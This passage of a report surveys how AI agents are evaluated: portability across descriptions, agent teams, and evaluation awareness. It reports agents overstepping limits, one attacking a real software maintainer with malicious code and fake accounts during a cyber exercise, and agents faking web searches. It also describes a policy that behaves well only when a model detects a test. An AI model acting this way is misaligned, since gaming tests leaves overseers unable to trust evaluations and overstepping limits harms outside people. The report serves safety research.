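To reduce this problem, the team tried each change on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and kept changes that raised the average rate of misbehaviour. This makes comparisons between factors fairer, but the environments still aren't typical of real use, because the team selected them for producing misbehaviour. A small test set built from the most striking failures of earlier agents has the same limitation.

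### Changes that should not matter

Some differences between environments ought to change an agent's behaviour, such as an outsider among the recipients of an email, but others ought not to, such as a different name for the outside firm. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) calls behaviour *portable* if it depends only on features that affect how good each action is, and not on how someone describes the situation.

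Portability is provably necessary for good behaviour when there is a single best way to act. An agent that always acts that way does the same thing under every equivalent description, so an agent that changes its behaviour between equivalent descriptions must be wrong under at least one of them. But an agent can be perfectly portable and still behave badly, for example by sending everyone the reminder about the lawsuit, whatever the firm is called.

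To measure portability, they used seven games from experimental economics:

1. Write 40 descriptions of a game, all with the same rules and payoffs.
2. Have a model play the game many times under each description, with different amounts at stake.
3. Using some of the descriptions, fit a formula that predicts the model's choice from the stakes.
4. Apply the formula to a description left out of the fit, and compare its predictions with those of a formula fitted to that description alone.

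The comparison uses the *total variation distance* between the two sets of paired predictions and actual choices, P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = max over f of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

Here f can be any function that gives a prediction and a choice a score from 0 to 1, and E is the average score. If the distance is 0.05, the average score can differ by at most 0.05, whichever f is used. The table gives the averages for four models.

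| Game | What the player decides | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery Choice | Which gamble to take | 0.05 |
| Beauty Contest | What number to guess, given what others may guess | 0.20 |
| Normal Form | Which move to make, given a table of payoffs | 0.20 |
| Public Goods | How much to pay into a shared pot | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum | How to divide money when an offer can be refused | 0.48 |
| Dictator | How much money to give away | 0.53 |
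| Trust | How much to entrust to a partner | 0.53 |

Findings about choosing between gambles carried over well, but findings about fairness or trust did not. This is discouraging for safety tests, because deciding whether to share a secret under social pressure looks more like a decision about fairness or trust. However, total variation is a strict measure, because it counts a small shift in a prediction as much as a large one. By a less strict measure, adding the description to the formula raised the share of variance it explained by only 0.08, or by 0.03 when the models reasoned in writing before choosing.

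Written reasoning lowered the average distance from 0.37 to 0.33 but raised it in Ultimatum. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, had distances of 0.05 in Lottery Choice and Normal Form and 0.13 in Beauty Contest. Dong and colleagues didn't test it in the four social games, where the other models did worst. The other models were fairly small or old by current standards, so newer ones may be steadier.

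Newer models still make mistakes on close variants of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in families of four. Each family is built from one simple question, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

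Some drop is inevitable, because errors add up. Four independent attempts with a 97% chance each will all succeed only 89% of the time. The original questions were also ones that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so an agent that works only with text might do better. These were single questions without tools, but an agent's task can include dozens of equally simple steps. A tester who runs each level once, in one wording, would see the 97% figure but not the lower one.

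### One agent or a team

The other parties in an environment can affect a model's behaviour even when they are copies of the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and even if everyone else costs only $500, the average is $1,445.

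A single agent and a team of nine each produced a program to detect sepsis, and each had to choose a compromise. In the team, one agent split the work among the other eight. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases on average than the single agent's, and the table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Drop in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
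| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

On this task, single-agent tests would have been a good guide to how a team of Sonnet 4.6 agents behaved, but a very poor guide for a team running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. Across all the tasks in the study, which also included a news recommender and ten consulting proposals, the gap between single-agent and team results showed no clear trend with capability. On one of the other tasks, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that single-agent results will hold for teams in general.

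Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and when they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's job. Users usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task, which can be sensible when it works alone but dangerous in a team. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and have the coordinator write down what safety required.

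Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The agents' problems and the remedies varied considerably between models and environments. A team leader and clear priorities helped with a shared budget, and stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with failed food orders.

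### How a general tendency can fit with different results

A model can have a stable tendency and still behave well in one environment and badly in the next. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives this idea a mathematical form, in which each task has a band of propensities that lead to success:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, a sets how sharply the probability of success falls at the edges, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The factor A scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band.

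One propensity in the study was a preference for red over blue. Suppose an agent would give up $50 to have red, and its task is to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, it picks red and fails. If the blue pot holds $200, it picks blue and succeeds. Its propensity is the same both times, but the first task has a much narrower band. To predict the result, a tester needs to know both the agent's propensity and the band for the new task.

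The study deliberately shifted the propensities of six model families towards one extreme or the other, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Including the models' capabilities improved the predictions further. This is direct evidence that a propensity can carry over between tasks, but it comes from easy multiple-choice questions and deliberate shifts. Natural differences between models may be smaller and harder to measure.

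The same reasoning helps explain why Petrova and Burden found a general factor while the four safety benchmarks in the survey ranked models no more consistently than chance (a Kendall's W of 0.10). Petrova and Burden averaged about 24 scenarios for each behaviour, which reduces the effect of any one scenario, and they used the same judge throughout. The four benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools and scoring, and some contain only one kind of attack. Both studies also suggest that resistance to attacks is partly separate from other good behaviour. Resistance to attacks was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of Petrova and Burden's 24 models, including the top three. In the survey, Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules under pressure to meet targets but did very badly on one of the two prompt-injection benchmarks.

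The correlations also depend on which models are tested. Petrova and Burden tested models ranging from small open ones to the best commercial ones of the time, and wide differences in general quality push correlations up. Suppose the general factor accounts for 54% of the variance in each behaviour, which gives the average correlation of 0.54. Among models whose general quality varies half as widely, that part of the variance shrinks to a quarter, and the correlation falls to 0.23.

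A company choosing an email assistant could therefore use a small, varied test set to rule out generally poor models. Differences between the few remaining good ones will depend more on the particular situation. To choose between them, the company would do better to test for leaks in its own setup, with several wordings of each request and as many agents as it plans to use.

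## Agents that recognise a test

Testing the email assistant in a company's own setup is informative only if it behaves there as it would on an ordinary working day. Language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, all the test environments share a feature that deployment lacks, however much they differ otherwise.

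### A policy that passes every test

An agent could follow this two-line policy:

1. If this looks like a test, do what the user would want.
2. Otherwise, send everyone the full summary, including the reminder about the lawsuit.

If the agent recognises every test, a tester will see only how it behaves when tested, even if the levels are as different as a hospital's mailbox and a law firm's. Drawing levels at random after training would expose a policy that relies on a list of tested levels, but not this one, because the agent would recognise the new levels as tests too.

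Srivastava's formula for the minimum error gives the same result. The triggers here are levels that don't look like tests, so no test contains one (ε = 0) and every real use does (δ = 1). If the harm is as large as possible (g = 1), the expected error is at least 25 percentage points, no matter how many tests the tester runs.

Some real models recognise tests almost perfectly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of its own runs and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional evaluation and 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT use. An agent that recognised tests this accurately and followed the two-line policy would fail in at most 1.1% of tests and in about 95% of real uses.

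That doesn't mean GPT-5.2 follows such a policy, or that it notices a test when nobody asks. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to follow a harmless version of such a policy, adding type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment.

### Separating the task from the setting

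An agent can recognise a test from an odd request or an implausible reply from a tool. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company. They used Petri, in which one model plays the user and the tools for another, and added a scaffold that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then compared three sets of records.

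| Records | Task | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Ordinary coding work by AISI staff | Claude Code |
| Re-created work | The same kind of work, from summaries of the real records | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Safety research with opportunities for sabotage | Simulated |

If a model can tell re-created work from real use, it must be detecting something in the simulated setting. If it can recognise only the sabotage tests, the task is more likely to be the cause than the setting.

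In one measurement, each model saw two records and picked the one more likely to come from an evaluation. Most models did slightly worse than chance at telling re-created work from real use. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The new scaffold was also more convincing than the original Petri, whose records Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked as more test-like 74% of the time.

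The 62% figure gives a rough limit on how much recognition could matter in this setting. Suppose an agent judges a share q of simulated runs and a share s of real runs to be tests. If it guesses whenever it judges both runs in a pair the same way, it would pick correctly in ½ + (q − s)/2 of pairs. An accuracy of 62% therefore means that q − s is 24 percentage points, and acting on the signal could change the failure rate by at most that much. This assumes that the model does its best when asked and has no better signal during the task.

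The limit covers only ordinary coding work. Every model still found the sabotage tests more test-like than real use, often because the situations were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues think some of this may be unavoidable, but argue that it wouldn't matter for tasks the agent also meets in deployment, since it would be just as suspicious there. That is reasonable, but a set of test environments chosen to differ as much as possible will contain many that the agent rarely or never meets in deployment, and those are probably the easiest to recognise as tests.

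The team also counted how often models mentioned a possible test without being asked. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the pre-release Opus 4.5. Opus was slightly better at identifying tests when asked, so its fewer mentions didn't mean it was less able to recognise them. Models often mentioned a possible test and then treated the scenario as real, so a mention doesn't show a firm belief.

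Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. They acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it.

### More realistic audits

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two measures to make tests harder to recognise. A realism classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the model under test sees it, and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also edited the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that hinted at a lack of oversight, and making opportunities to misbehave appear later and less obviously.

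Across ten models, both measures generally reduced how often models said they were in a test. On Claude models, the median reduction was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These reductions are relative, so a model that had said it was in a test in 40% of runs would still say so in about 21% with both measures.

Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some had missed the opportunity among the mundane details. An agent that behaves well in a more realistic level may therefore have failed to notice the opportunity to misbehave. A tester has to check for this, as Baek and colleagues did in the data-leakage study.

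### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If suspicion falls by almost half and misbehaviour hardly changes, the suspicion may never have mattered much. Or the models may still have recognised the tests but stopped mentioning it. Anthropic reduced only the suspicion that models voiced, and had no firm evidence about any they kept to themselves.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show that a model can have internal signs of recognising a test without expressing suspicion in its answers. They looked for a pattern in the internal activations of six open models that separates benchmark questions from real users' messages. Given a random example of each, the pattern in each model's best layer would correctly tell them apart more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of the models' answers to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of suspicion,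 and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers contained one (the correlation was always below 0.19). The benchmark questions also differed from the users' messages in topic and style, which may explain part of the internal difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling that response are separate abilities.

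Experiments that manipulate test recognition have found clearer effects. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, adding or removing test-aware reasoning in a model's written thoughts changes how often the model acts covertly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress voiced suspicion of being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios that offered a tempting chance to do so.

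These experiments show that recognising a test can change behaviour in some models and situations, even if the average effect is small. The size of the effect is uncertain because altering activations may change more than the model's suspicion. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a leading model's alignment. Heidari and colleagues report that the model had mentioned being in a test too often for the evaluator to trust the results.

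### The July 2026 incident

An agent can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, with internet access left on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

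Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked them because it thought they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the run from just before the attack. In long tasks, a scaffold periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The team added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and then let the model continue with simulated tools.

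With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But its answers to direct questions changed, and after about four clarifications it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So a mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, because the model's invalid arguments all favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. The results also suggest that a model's answer about whether a situation is real can be a poor guide to what it will do there.

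The replays cover one attack in a cybersecurity exercise, so they don't show how Mythos 5 would behave in ordinary office work. They were also simulations, so a model that doubted the clarifications would have been right.

The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. The table shows how often five of them tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

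| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The newer Claude models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs, which would put its failure rate below 1% if the runs were random draws from real use. That limit doesn't apply to situations the model wouldn't suspect of being tests.

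GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. It said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more often than it would have in a real exercise. But models sometimes say such things in real use too. In 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. The team therefore recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model suspects that its conduct is being tested, because the suspicion may be causing it.

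### Tests built from real use

One reply is to make tests out of real use. Williams and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use another model to check the responses for misbehaviour, and treat the rate of each kind as a forecast.
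4. After release, compare the forecasts with the rates in real use.

On all three of the team's measures, the rate at which GPT-5.2 appeared to take these simulations for tests was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real use. Suppose it took 14% of the simulations for tests, which is 2.6 times its rate for real use. A policy that recognised tests equally well, and misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect one, would misbehave in the other 86% of the simulations, so the test would expose it almost immediately.

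Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The team also compared the method with tests made from difficult past prompts, for the kinds of misbehaviour where this was possible. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

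The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real setups.

Such differences are harder to avoid with agents, whose actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a model to simulate the tools for OpenAI's internal coding agent. At first, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions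 of online services. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) takes a related approach and runs the tested model inside the real deployment scaffold.

Few outside testers have conversation records like OpenAI's. When the team used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Even a developer's records can't show how people will use a new ability. They also contain few rare events, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

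A tester with only a few levels could build them by making deliberate changes to real records. For the email assistant, the tester might take a real meeting summary, with permission and with private details replaced, and add one outside recipient. The setting would stay close to real use, and the added recipient would test whether the agent keeps the reminder about the lawsuit from outsiders. The tester could then use Souly and colleagues' pairwise comparison to check whether the agent can tell the altered record from an unaltered one.
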